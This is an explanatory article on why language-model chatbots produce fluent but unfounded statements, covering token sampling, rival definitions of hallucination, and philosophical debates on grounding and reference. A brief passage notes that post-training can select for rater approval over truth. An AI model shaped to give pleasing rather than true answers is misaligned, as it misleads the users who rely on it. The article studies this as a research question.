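# Fluent but unfounded text from language models: grounding, truthfulness and relevance

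## How a chatbot produces an answer, and when an answer is unfounded

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far, and can therefore write text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people, often with web search and other tools attached. Chatbots write fluently on almost any subject, even when nothing supports what they write. Researchers usually call the resulting errors hallucinations, though they disagree about which errors count.

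On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. They report the test in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a *Nature* paper written mostly by current and former OpenAI staff. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the initials, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A diagram in the paper shows "Production Guild of Great Britain" and "I don't know" as better answers.

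### One token after another

Language models handle text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. At each step a neural network takes in the text so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

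Each factor is the probability of token $w_i$ given all the tokens before it. No step in this loop looks up facts in a record. What the model has learned about the world can affect the output only by changing these probabilities.

Suppose a language model is completing the sentence "The public library in Ardle Bay opened in", where Ardle Bay is an invented town and each year is a single token. If the model's training text included a lot about small-town libraries but nothing about this one, the model might assign probabilities of 26% to "1928", 24% to "1931", 22% to "1934" and 18% to "1926", with the remaining 10% spread over everything else. All four years make a grammatical, specific and believable sentence. In this example the library opened in 1931, so the other three sentences are false.

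How the program picks its token matters less than one might hope. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, and so writes "1928" every time anyone asks. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the answer changes from run to run and comes out true about one time in four. Developers can also set a temperature $T$, which divides the network's raw scores $s(w)$ before the program turns them into probabilities:

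$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, whether or not they are true, and a high one spreads it out. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 90% of the probability. In an example from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides, unrestricted sampling continues "The city of Paris is" with "accordion Tuesday gravel", while nucleus sampling at 90% continues it with a remark about the city's architecture. For Ardle Bay, the same setting would keep exactly the four years, so it would filter out gibberish but could still produce a wrong year.

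Common phrasing can also lead a model to get facts wrong even when they are in its input. The computational linguists van Deemter and Reiter give a medical example in *"Lying" in computer-generated texts*: if "and sneezing" often follows "coughing" on the internet, a system may report that a patient coughs and sneezes when the patient only coughs.

### Training, search and abstention

The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust it so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, this text carries no labels that mark statements as true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution. Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text, but the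 year a particular library opened follows no pattern that a model could learn.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a chatbot. People write example answers and rate the model's attempts, and developers use the ratings to make well-rated kinds of answer more probable. This reduces errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint by the same team, cites evidence that training on human feedback makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Errors about obscure facts are presumably harder to correct this way, since a rater who has never heard of PGGB has little reason to mark down a confident expansion of it.

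When a chatbot searches the web, it sends out a query, software copies the retrieved passages into the context, and the model continues from there. A page that gives the year of the Ardle Bay library could raise the probability of "1931" from 24% to near certainty. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) accepts that retrieval substantially reduces hallucination, but lists ways it falls short. A model may misread the page, or fail to settle a conflict between two pages or between a page and what it learned in training. Some answers are on no page and need inference, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. The page may also be wrong. And a chatbot with a search tool does not always use it. In the PGGB test, none of the three chatbots seems to have searched the web, though the sentence about this in the methods section of Kalai and colleagues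 is garbled.

A chatbot can also abstain, by saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to guess. In May 2025 the team behind the PGGB test asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. Models differ widely in how often they abstain. In figures OpenAI published in September 2025 for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and the older o4-mini 24%. But gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and was wrong on 26%, whereas o4-mini abstained on 1% and was wrong on 75%.

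### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means a perception without a matching external stimulus. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, justify borrowing it on the grounds that the text similarly seems to rest on something real but does not. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, objects that the term wrongly places the error in perception, and prefers "confabulation". According to a critical piece from the United Nations University, the term shifts blame from companies to machines. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues for "bullshit" instead.

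The definition of hallucination that Ji and colleagues call standard is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". It suits translation and summarising, which start from a source text. In an influential early study, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators compared one-sentence summaries with the 500 BBC articles behind them and found unsupported material in more than 70% of the summaries. Some unsupported material was true. One system, for example, correctly added the year 2016 to a story about the London mayoral election, although the article never gives the year. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and are willing to tolerate it in a good summary. Such cases were rare, as over 90% of the additions that went beyond the article were erroneous.

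When a chatbot answers a question without a source document, a definition of hallucination needs another standard for judging the answer. Some definitions use truth. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", and the *Nature* paper likewise describes confident, plausible falsehoods. Other definitions still require support from a source, but treat the training data as that source. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, call an output hallucinated when it is inconsistent with the training data or with the input, and treat factual correctness as a separate matter. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction.

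The library shows where the two camps part.

| Case | The answer and what lies behind it | Hallucination if it means a plausible falsehood? | Hallucination if it means a statement without support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and supported | "1931", the year in several town histories in the training text | No | No |
| True by a lucky guess | "1931", drawn from four likely years with nothing about this library to go on | No | Yes |
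| False but faithful to a bad source | "1913", copied from a web page with a misprint | Yes | No |
| False and unsupported | "1928", drawn in the same way as the lucky guess | Yes | Yes |

The model can produce either the correct "1931" or the wrong "1928" from the same state, depending only on the random draw. A definition based on falsehood covers only "1928". That is reasonable for a reader who wants to know how often answers are wrong, but less helpful to an engineer who wants to find the fault. The definition also covers the misprint, where the model copied its source accurately but still gave the reader the wrong year.

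An answer can agree with its source and be false, or contradict its source and be true. Bang and colleagues imagine asking a model whose training data end in September 2023 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" agrees with the training data but is false by late 2024, because Paris has hosted the Games since. They count this as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. They also describe a user who supplies a document placing the 2024 Games in Cape Town and asks where the Games took place according to the document. By their definition, a model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated, even though Paris did host the Games. The distinction also matters when choosing a remedy, because abstention prevents unsupported answers but adds no knowledge, while retrieval adds knowledge that someone may still have to check.

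Support is harder to observe. Nobody can tell from the output alone whether the system that wrote "2016" had learned the date of the election or had produced a likely year. Bang and colleagues therefore assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and they ask about things that do not exist, such as a made-up bookshop in Hong Kong, because no training text can support an answer about them. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) formally defines a statement $s$ as a factual hallucination when $x \not\models s$ for every training item $x$, meaning that no item entails it or gives evidence for it. This definition is too strict if taken literally, because a sound conclusion from two documents together may not follow from either of them alone.

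The difference between false and unsupported statements hardly matters in the idealised theory of Kalai and colleagues. Their 2025 preprint assumes training data without errors, so every false statement is also unsupported and the misprint row is empty. Real training text contains many misprints, and even with perfect data a model can make a lucky guess, which is true but unsupported.

The preprint calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials, although the word in the prompt has only one. A hallucination is extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world, as the PGGB answers do. Older papers define these terms differently. For Maynez and colleagues, intrinsic errors distort material from the source and extrinsic errors add material that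 the source does not contain, so extrinsic errors include true statements like "2016".

Liu and colleagues try to cover all of these cases with one definition. An evaluator must first specify a reference world (what counts as true for the task), a view (which part of that world the model has access to) and a conflict policy (which source to follow when two disagree). An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those rules. Suppose the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the prompt, but correct if it is the real world. The definition handles the misprint in the same way, but it doesn't cover the lucky guess because it counts only false claims. It also leaves out claims whose truth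 is unknown, while *Loki's Dance of Illusions* counts unverifiable information that a model presents as fact.

The most useful broad definition, which covers both camps, is that a hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or unfounded. An unfounded statement has no support from a source or from reliable learned knowledge, though it may happen to be true. Under this definition, every row of the table except the top one counts as hallucination, and a hallucination rate means little without knowing which of those rows the study counted.

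### The difficulty of scoring truthfulness

Even after choosing a definition of hallucination, graders still have to decide how to apply it. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) applied three published error schemes to a toy task in which a system has to describe a cheap Italian restaurant. Under one scheme, the output "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" is a hallucination plus an omission. Under another it is an intrinsic hallucination, and the third has no obvious category for it. He proposes asking instead whether the output follows logically from the input and the input from the output, which sorts texts into well matched, too weak, too strong, independent and contradictory. This works only where the task is to put a given input into words. An open question provides no such input, so the grader has to judge what is objectively true and whether the answer is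 informative enough. Van Deemter doubts that anyone can always do so objectively for a political essay.

Even when the facts are known, people may disagree about whether a statement is accurate because they interpret ordinary words differently. For example, they may disagree about whether a temperature above 22 degrees makes it "a warm day". Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, reports that readers disagreed about the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" because some take a basketball frontcourt to be three players and others two. A simple count of errors also ignores how serious each one is. A false note that a patient was vomiting can lead to the wrong treatment, but a false note that the patient's wife was vomiting probably cannot. Reiter would also count as an error any statement that leads the reader to a false belief, even if it is literally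 true, which would move some answers out of the top row of the table.

The *Nature* paper avoids these difficulties by proving its results about an abstract set of errors, whatever that set contains. But anyone who grades real answers has to decide case by case what counts as an error. Van Deemter and Reiter concede that, although they and others have protocols for finding factual errors in a text, they cannot yet combine those errors into a fair score, because nobody knows how to measure the impact of each one.

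## What it means for language to be grounded in the world

Engineers call a chatbot's answer grounded when a document supports it. Philosophers and linguists use the word for something more basic, namely whatever makes the word "library" about libraries. An answer can have one kind of grounding without the other. No document supported the chatbot's sentence "The public library in Ardle Bay opened in 1928", and the year was merely plausible. Yet the sentence seems to be about a particular building, which is the only reason the building's history can show it to be false. Some researchers deny that a language model's sentences are about anything.

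### Five senses of grounding

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of "grounding" that researchers often conflate. Each sense describes a connection between a representation, such as a word, a map or an internal state of a brain or network, and a different kind of thing.

| Sense | What the representation connects to | A system that has it | A system that lacks it |
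|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing in the world that it is about | The visual cortex, where some neurons detect edges in the scene | Ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Paris" |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations in the same system | A footballer, whose concept of a football includes the feel and sound of a kick | GPT-3, a language model that learned from text alone |
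| Relational | Other words or representations | GPT-3, whose representation of "dog" lies close to that of "pet" | A thermometer, whose reading has no links to other representations |
| Communicative | What the other party takes the words to mean | Two people on a bad phone line who ask each other to repeat things | A recorded station announcement |
| Epistemic | A store of information | MYCIN, a 1970s program that searched medical rules to diagnose blood infections | A random sentence generator |

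Communicative grounding builds common ground, which is what the participants in a conversation assume they all know and accept. Epistemic grounding, in its narrow sense, links a word to an entry in a knowledge base. In a broader sense, it links a statement to the evidence or source that supports it, which is what engineers usually mean by "grounding". A chatbot can ground its statements this way by searching the web, or arguably by drawing on facts stored in its parameters during training.

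Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding connects words to the world. Sensorimotor grounding ties a word to an image or a movement plan inside the same system, but does not explain how the image came to be about anything. The same question applies to a database entry and to the words that two speakers agree on. They allow one exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them.

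### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. AI programs of the time mostly manipulated symbols by explicit rules. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT in 1968, carried out typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks. It could do this only because Winograd had programmed what "red" and "block" corresponded to.

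Harnad imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters the learner looks up is defined only by other strings. The learner could eventually work out which strings go with which, but no entry would connect a string to an actual horse or stone. Someone who already reads Chinese could say what the entries mean, but that meaning would come from the reader. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system's symbols could have intrinsic meaning, which does not depend on an outside interpreter.

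Harnad was asking only whether a system's symbols mean anything, although people often treat his question as a version of John Searle's Chinese room (1980). Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese following a rulebook to produce convincing Chinese replies, and asked whether such a system understands. A neuron that detects edges may represent an edge without understanding edges, and the defenders of language models discussed below mostly claim only this kind of representation for the models.

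Harnad thought a system could solve the problem by connecting a basic stock of symbols to its senses. A neural network would pick out the features that mark a horse or a stripe, and the system could then learn "zebra" from a description such as "striped horse". Today's language models are also neural networks, but they are pretrained on text rather than sensory input. They turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether these vectors are about anything beyond patterns in language, and call this updated version of Harnad's problem the vector grounding problem.

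### The octopus test

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), makes the best-known argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone. It defines form as any observable realisation of language, such as ink marks, sounds or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate.

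In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. Then it cuts B off and answers in B's place. It handles small talk easily because new small talk resembles the messages it has already seen.

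*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, retells the two harder messages that follow. In the first, A designs a catapult for coconuts, sends detailed instructions and asks what B thinks. The octopus might be able to reply convincingly with vague praise. In the second, an angry bear is chasing A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks for advice. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is and has no earlier exchange to copy, so it cannot help, and A finds out that something is wrong.

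Bender and Koller use the octopus story to argue that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn ...". According to Guerzhoy's (2024) summary in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, the story also predicts that the octopus's shallow understanding must show once the questions get complicated enough.

The prediction has not held up well. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, having trained on far more text about both than two islanders could exchange. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) attributes the octopus's failure to new events beyond what it has learned, and adds that the octopus test has drawbacks similar to those of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human. Good answers do not refute the claim of principle, since Bender and Koller can reply that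 the reader supplies the meaning. But the argument then no longer depends on the bear example, only on the assumption that text alone contains nothing of the relation between words and the world.

An early reply, *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), conceded that no language model could by itself carry out an instruction in the world, but argued that one could in principle master language much as a human does. The claim about what is possible in principle covers only systems trained purely on form. Many chatbots have since been trained on images, and nearly all have been trained on human judgements of their answers. There is a separate dispute about whether this additional training matters.

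### Meaning from relations among words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that the octopus might be able to learn meaning from text alone. On their view, a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts, and a word like "unicorn" can have such a role without referring to anything that exists. If text reveals enough of these roles, a model trained on text can learn much of what words mean.

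There is good evidence that text reveals a lot of the world's structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe several experiments. Liétard and colleagues (2021) tried to use the internal states of language models to predict the GPS coordinates of cities and whether two countries share a border. All the models beat chance, and larger ones did better. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 some colour words with their numerical colour codes, and it did well at giving the codes for colours it had not been shown. Another team compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images and could translate between their representations with a simple linear map. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar match, good enough to retrieve visual concepts from representations of text alone.

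The trouble is that matching structures are easy to come by. The mathematician Max Newman made the point in 1928. Suppose a model's words stand in some relation $R$, for example "is similar in meaning to". Take any collection with the same number of members, such as grains of sand, and pair each word $a$ with a grain $f(a)$. Now define a relation among the grains:

$$R' = \{(f(a), f(b)) : (a,b) \in R\}$$

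The grains under $R'$ have exactly the same structure as the words under $R$, but the words are not about sand, so structure alone cannot determine what a word refers to.

Defenders can rightly answer that distances between cities and similarities between colours are natural relations, not ones invented to fit, which makes the experimental matches much more impressive than the match with the sand. But in the colour experiment, the researchers supplied some correct pairs before testing the rest. Those pairs linked the structure to actual colours, and something must also provide that link for a language model outside the laboratory. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that structure can contribute to reference once causes and history have established such a link.

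### Reference inherited from human speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) find the link between words and the world in the words' history. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on how it came down to the speaker, not on what the speaker knows or has experienced. In a well-known example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, many people believe only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic. This is false, because Richard Dedekind discovered them. These people still refer to Peano when they use his name, because their use of it goes back through teachers and books to people who knew him.

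The same reasoning applies to a model's training text. When the octopus taps the cable, it receives words that A and B have used for coconuts and bears, rather than bare clicks. When it sends "coconut" back, the word can refer to coconuts even though the octopus could not recognise one. Koch (2025) develops a stronger version of the argument for proper names and some related terms.

The best objection starts from Kripke's own requirement that whoever picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. It is far from obvious that a language model intends anything, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, conclude that it cannot have the intentions that meaning requires.

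Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main evidence is ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they think she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat" even against the more natural interpretation. Now suppose a model writes, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." The glasses could be on either woman and belong to either. They argue that nothing determines which reading is right, because there is no intention behind the sentence, and so the model has asserted nothing. They extend the argument to all words, because any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages and a speaker's intention has to determine which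 one is meant. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada.

This shows that intentions often settle what a human speaker means, but it is less convincing as an argument that every chatbot answer is meaningless. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the word "tall", they set aside outputs that get their interpretation from a user's prompt, as most chatbot answers do. If a user asks when the library in Ardle Bay opened, the question already fixes which library and which language. Their view also has the awkward consequence that the wrong answer "1928" would not be false, because it would not be a statement at all. They soften this by allowing that people can still get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from outputs that only seem meaningful. On either view, a reader who believes the answer "1928" has the wrong year.

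### The case from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière want to show that a model's internal states are about things in the world, which is a more demanding claim. The journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (February 2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about a thing. The state must carry information about the thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

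Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it, because a state can misrepresent only if it has a function. Smoke carries information about fire, but that is not its function, so smoke without fire is not a mistake. Evolution kept edge-detecting neurons because their activity correlates with edges in the scene, so their function is to detect edges. When they respond to Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people see edges that are not there, they misrepresent the scene.

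Language models carry information about the world indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this rules out grounding. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it.

Selection is the harder condition to meet, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. *The Vector Grounding Problem* appeals to post-training here. In its toy example, human judges compare pairs of answers purely for truthfulness, and developers adjust the model to make the more truthful answer more likely. Success now depends on facts outside the text, and the process preserves internal states that help produce true answers because those states track facts. A model that sometimes hallucinates can still meet the condition, just as a neuron that responds to an illusory edge still has the function of detecting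 edges.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone may be enough for grounding in some domains. Othello-GPT is a small network trained only to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal states encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. But Othello has a fixed set of pieces and strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect ordinary text to produce such states only in limited areas.

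If selection is what counts, adding a camera or a robot body does not automatically help. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with their captions. Its text representations connect to image representations, which gives it some sensorimotor grounding, but its training rewarded only correct matching. In SayCan, a language model breaks spoken instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. The network would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could want, but it would still be learning from recordings of people's contact with the world.

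Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, though training can make them matter. In a 2026 blog post, they point to newer robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links perception to action and success. Some of these models' internal states persist through training because they help the system change the world as intended.

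Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that post-training, a fairly marginal procedure, should determine whether a model's states are about anything, given that pretraining supplies most of the model's ability. The reply is that ability and meaning are separate, since even very simple organisms have states that represent things. This reply seems right but incomplete.

A more serious problem is that ratings select for approval, which can differ from truth where raters cannot check the answer, as with PGGB. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and in practice they also reward what they like. A state that survives training because it predicts approval has the function of tracking approval. One commenter on the blog post made the related point that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers for successful behaviour, and that in both cases a human decides what success is. The argument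 from post-training is therefore strongest where raters checked the facts, and Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict it to domains where tuning emphasised accuracy.

An objection similar to Harnad's dictionary argument applies to the uranium comparison. People can learn about uranium from a book because they have already learned words like "metal" and "heavy" by handling things. A text-only model has learned no words this way. The 2026 post concedes that complete dependence on human go-betweens is a substantial difference from the biological case, but it still treats an indirect link as a link. Anyone who thinks that some words must be learned by direct contact will reject the argument at this step.

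### Referential profiles and the organism's point of view

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that reference can pass through text but thinks the usual picture of it, which philosophers often describe as a word hooking onto an object, is too simple. Rhee, a physicist, points out that nobody can inspect such a hook in another person's mind. People judge that someone is referring to Paris from what that person can do with the word: tell the Paris in France from the one in Texas, accept corrections, explain how the city relates to other things and return to the topic later.

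Rhee calls the structure behind reference a referential profile. In a human, it includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, feelings and habits of correction, all directed at the same thing. A language model gets only what human practice has left in text, which training converts into numerical relations among its weights and activations. Rhee cites studies that found features inside models corresponding to particular entities, but calls this evidence indirect. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language and differs from the human kind.

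This helps to explain how an inherited word can guide what a model does, which the word's history alone does not explain. But a profile can describe something that doesn't exist. A model asked about the invented Hong Kong bookshop in the tests by Bang and colleagues could describe the shop, distinguish it from its rivals and accept a correction to its address. All of that would look like reference, even though the shop doesn't exist. Rhee needs the history of human use to distinguish this case from one in which the word refers to something real.

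Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects the whole approach. He agrees that referential grounding is the only one of the five senses relevant to the vector grounding problem, but holds that organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them, and that very basic minds do so without representing anything. On that view, a better training signal would not help a language model. The view captures a real difference between an animal and a chatbot, but it is less clear why a sentence can be about a library only if it comes from a creature to which the world matters. At the other extreme, Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues that models have real semantics and understanding, not a simulation of them.

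### Which senses bear on truth

Referential grounding determines whether a sentence can be true or false, but does not make it more likely to be one or the other. "The library opened in 1931" and "The library opened in 1928" can both refer to the same building, but at least one of them is wrong.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a network whose parameters, set at random, happen to match those of a fully trained chatbot exactly. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the network's states refer to nothing because they have no history. But given the same prompts and the same random draws, it would produce the same words as the chatbot, including the same wrong dates. The example separates reference from accuracy, but it leaves open whether missing reference could explain false answers in some other way.

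Relational grounding also belongs mainly to meaning. It can establish definitional truths, such as "bachelors are unmarried", but not the year a library opened. Communicative grounding settles which meaning is intended, for example whether "boot" means part of a car. Sensorimotor grounding gives meaning to words like "red" and "heavy". A camera or thermometer can also help a system make accurate statements, but this is epistemic grounding because the reading serves as evidence.

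Epistemic grounding is the sense that bears directly on whether a statement is likely to be true. It does not guarantee truth, because the source may be wrong, like the web page with the misprinted year.

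## Does lack of grounding lead to false statements?

Many critics think that chatbots say false things because their words have no connection to the world. Quadri (2024), in the informal essay *Why Does AI Lie So Much?*, contrasts them with a child who points at a tree and shouts "Tree!", and blames their "incurable hallucinations" on their lack of such experience. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), people who discuss facts share some settled knowledge, such as that Latvia is a country, and expect each other to stick to the truth. The paper argues that a language model has neither the knowledge nor the expectation, so a hallucination is "a particular kind of common ground failure". Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, call transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, "coherence engines" that must produce fluent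 text but lack "existential grounding".

In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a case from May 2025. The American actor Harry Shearer had sent him a biography of Shearer from AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results. It described Shearer as British and gave his role in the film *This Is Spinal Tap* as David Stanhill. Shearer is from Los Angeles and played Derek Smalls. Marcus thinks "British" came from word statistics, because many entertainers are British and the word often appears near words about entertainers. He adds that language models never check their facts and have no model of the world to check them against.

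These writers differ in detail, and none of them sets the reasoning out in steps, but their explanations share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns from text alone.
2. Text alone gives it no way to check a statement against the world.
3. Its training therefore rewards plausible statements, not true ones.
4. Plausible statements are often false.
5. So a language model will make fluent false statements.

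### Evidence in text

The first premise no longer describes chatbots, many of which also learn from images and human ratings and can use search engines and other tools. Shearer's biography came from a search engine, which had access to most of the right facts. Marcus points out that a two-second search for Shearer's Wikipedia page would have turned them up. The premise still holds in a narrower form, since a chatbot that answers without searching relies mostly on what it learned in pretraining.

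The second premise resembles the octopus test, but it concerns checking statements, not learning what words mean. It conflates whether text contains evidence about the world with whether anything in training uses that evidence as a check. Text certainly contains evidence, because people who saw things happen wrote much of it. The relations between words that a model learns are also, as Rhee argues, traces of how people have dealt with the things themselves. Similarly, a historian of the 1840s can't observe the period, but she can catch many errors by comparing the accounts of independent witnesses.

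Senses often wouldn't help a chatbot get facts right. A camera outside the Ardle Bay library would show the building but not the year it opened, unless there was a plaque, which is more text. The same goes for Adam Kalai's birthday and the meaning of "PGGB". People learn facts like these from documents or from each other, so a chatbot that gets them wrong is missing a record of them.

The second premise does hold where the training text lacks the relevant information, or where its writers all share a mistake. It also holds for pretraining in another sense, since no step compares a claim with the evidence against it, even when the text contains both.

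### When plausible statements are true

The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the standard version of the third premise. Training teaches a model to produce plausible continuations, not true ones, so when the model lacks the answer, its most probable continuation still looks fluent and confident. Kalai and colleagues agree that next-word prediction optimises plausibility, and add that it would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

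Training that rewards plausibility can also reward truth indirectly. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that predicting text as well as possible may require mostly true beliefs about the world, and that later training often rewards true answers directly. In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), the philosopher Jakub Mácha disputes this. He argues that aiming for the most probable statement is different from aiming for the true one, even if a model's output is often both, as with "The capital of France is Paris". His counterexample is the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains, which one study he cites found to be substantially more common in large text collections than the correct statement.

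Chalmers and Mácha are each right about different facts. According to Kalai and colleagues, pretrained models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because capitals appear often in the training text. For a birthday that appears in no training text, 364 of the 365 plausible answers are wrong. The fourth premise, that plausible statements are often false, is therefore true of some subjects and not others. Post-training can make true statements more or less common, because raters can reward pleasing answers as well as true ones.

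So far the argument supports only the conclusion that a model will tend to produce falsehoods on subjects where its training text leaves many answers about equally plausible, or where people often repeat a mistake. This is a more modest conclusion than the argument's defenders want.

### False or merely meaningless

Quadri's essay opens with an invented sentence, "Hulabalu hubla hubu haba hablo." He imagines training a neural network on a billion sentences like it. The network would learn the patterns and write more of the same. Quadri takes this to show the root of hallucination, but none of the network's sentences would be false, because gibberish makes no claims.

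A false statement has to be about something. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use the Peano example to show that a speaker needs to know very little to meet this condition, since someone whose only belief about Peano is wrong can still say something false about him.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) goes further and argues that even n-gram models, which choose each word based only on the few words before it, produce meaningful text. If so, a program with no plausible claim to understanding can still write false sentences. But if a chatbot's words refer to nothing, its errors are not falsehoods at all. In either case, missing reference doesn't explain why the model wrote "1928" instead of "1931". The argument that lack of grounding leads to false statements therefore has to be about a lack of epistemic grounding, meaning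 missing evidence.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, give a formal definition of hallucination that makes this dependence on evidence clear. Let $h$ be a person's situation, including what they know and what they want to find out. $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable content in that situation. $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set of claims that a reader would find in the model's output. The model does not hallucinate when

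$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

In other words, everything the model claims is something a careful reader of good sources could also have concluded.

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models have no direct access to the world and get around the symbol grounding problem by exploiting content that people have already grounded. But their definition of hallucination does not depend on direct access, because the standard they use is what a person could learn by reading. Their diagram includes an arrow for human experience, such as seeing that snow is white, but they state that it plays no part in their analysis of hallucination.

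Floridi and colleagues also call hallucinations intrinsic to the architecture of language models. Their definition alone does not show that. A model that makes no claims has an empty $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$, which is a subset of every set, so by this definition the model does not hallucinate. They say in a footnote that they mean to count unwarranted statements, which may be true by accident, but the definition misses these because a lucky "1931" belongs to $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ however the model arrived at it.

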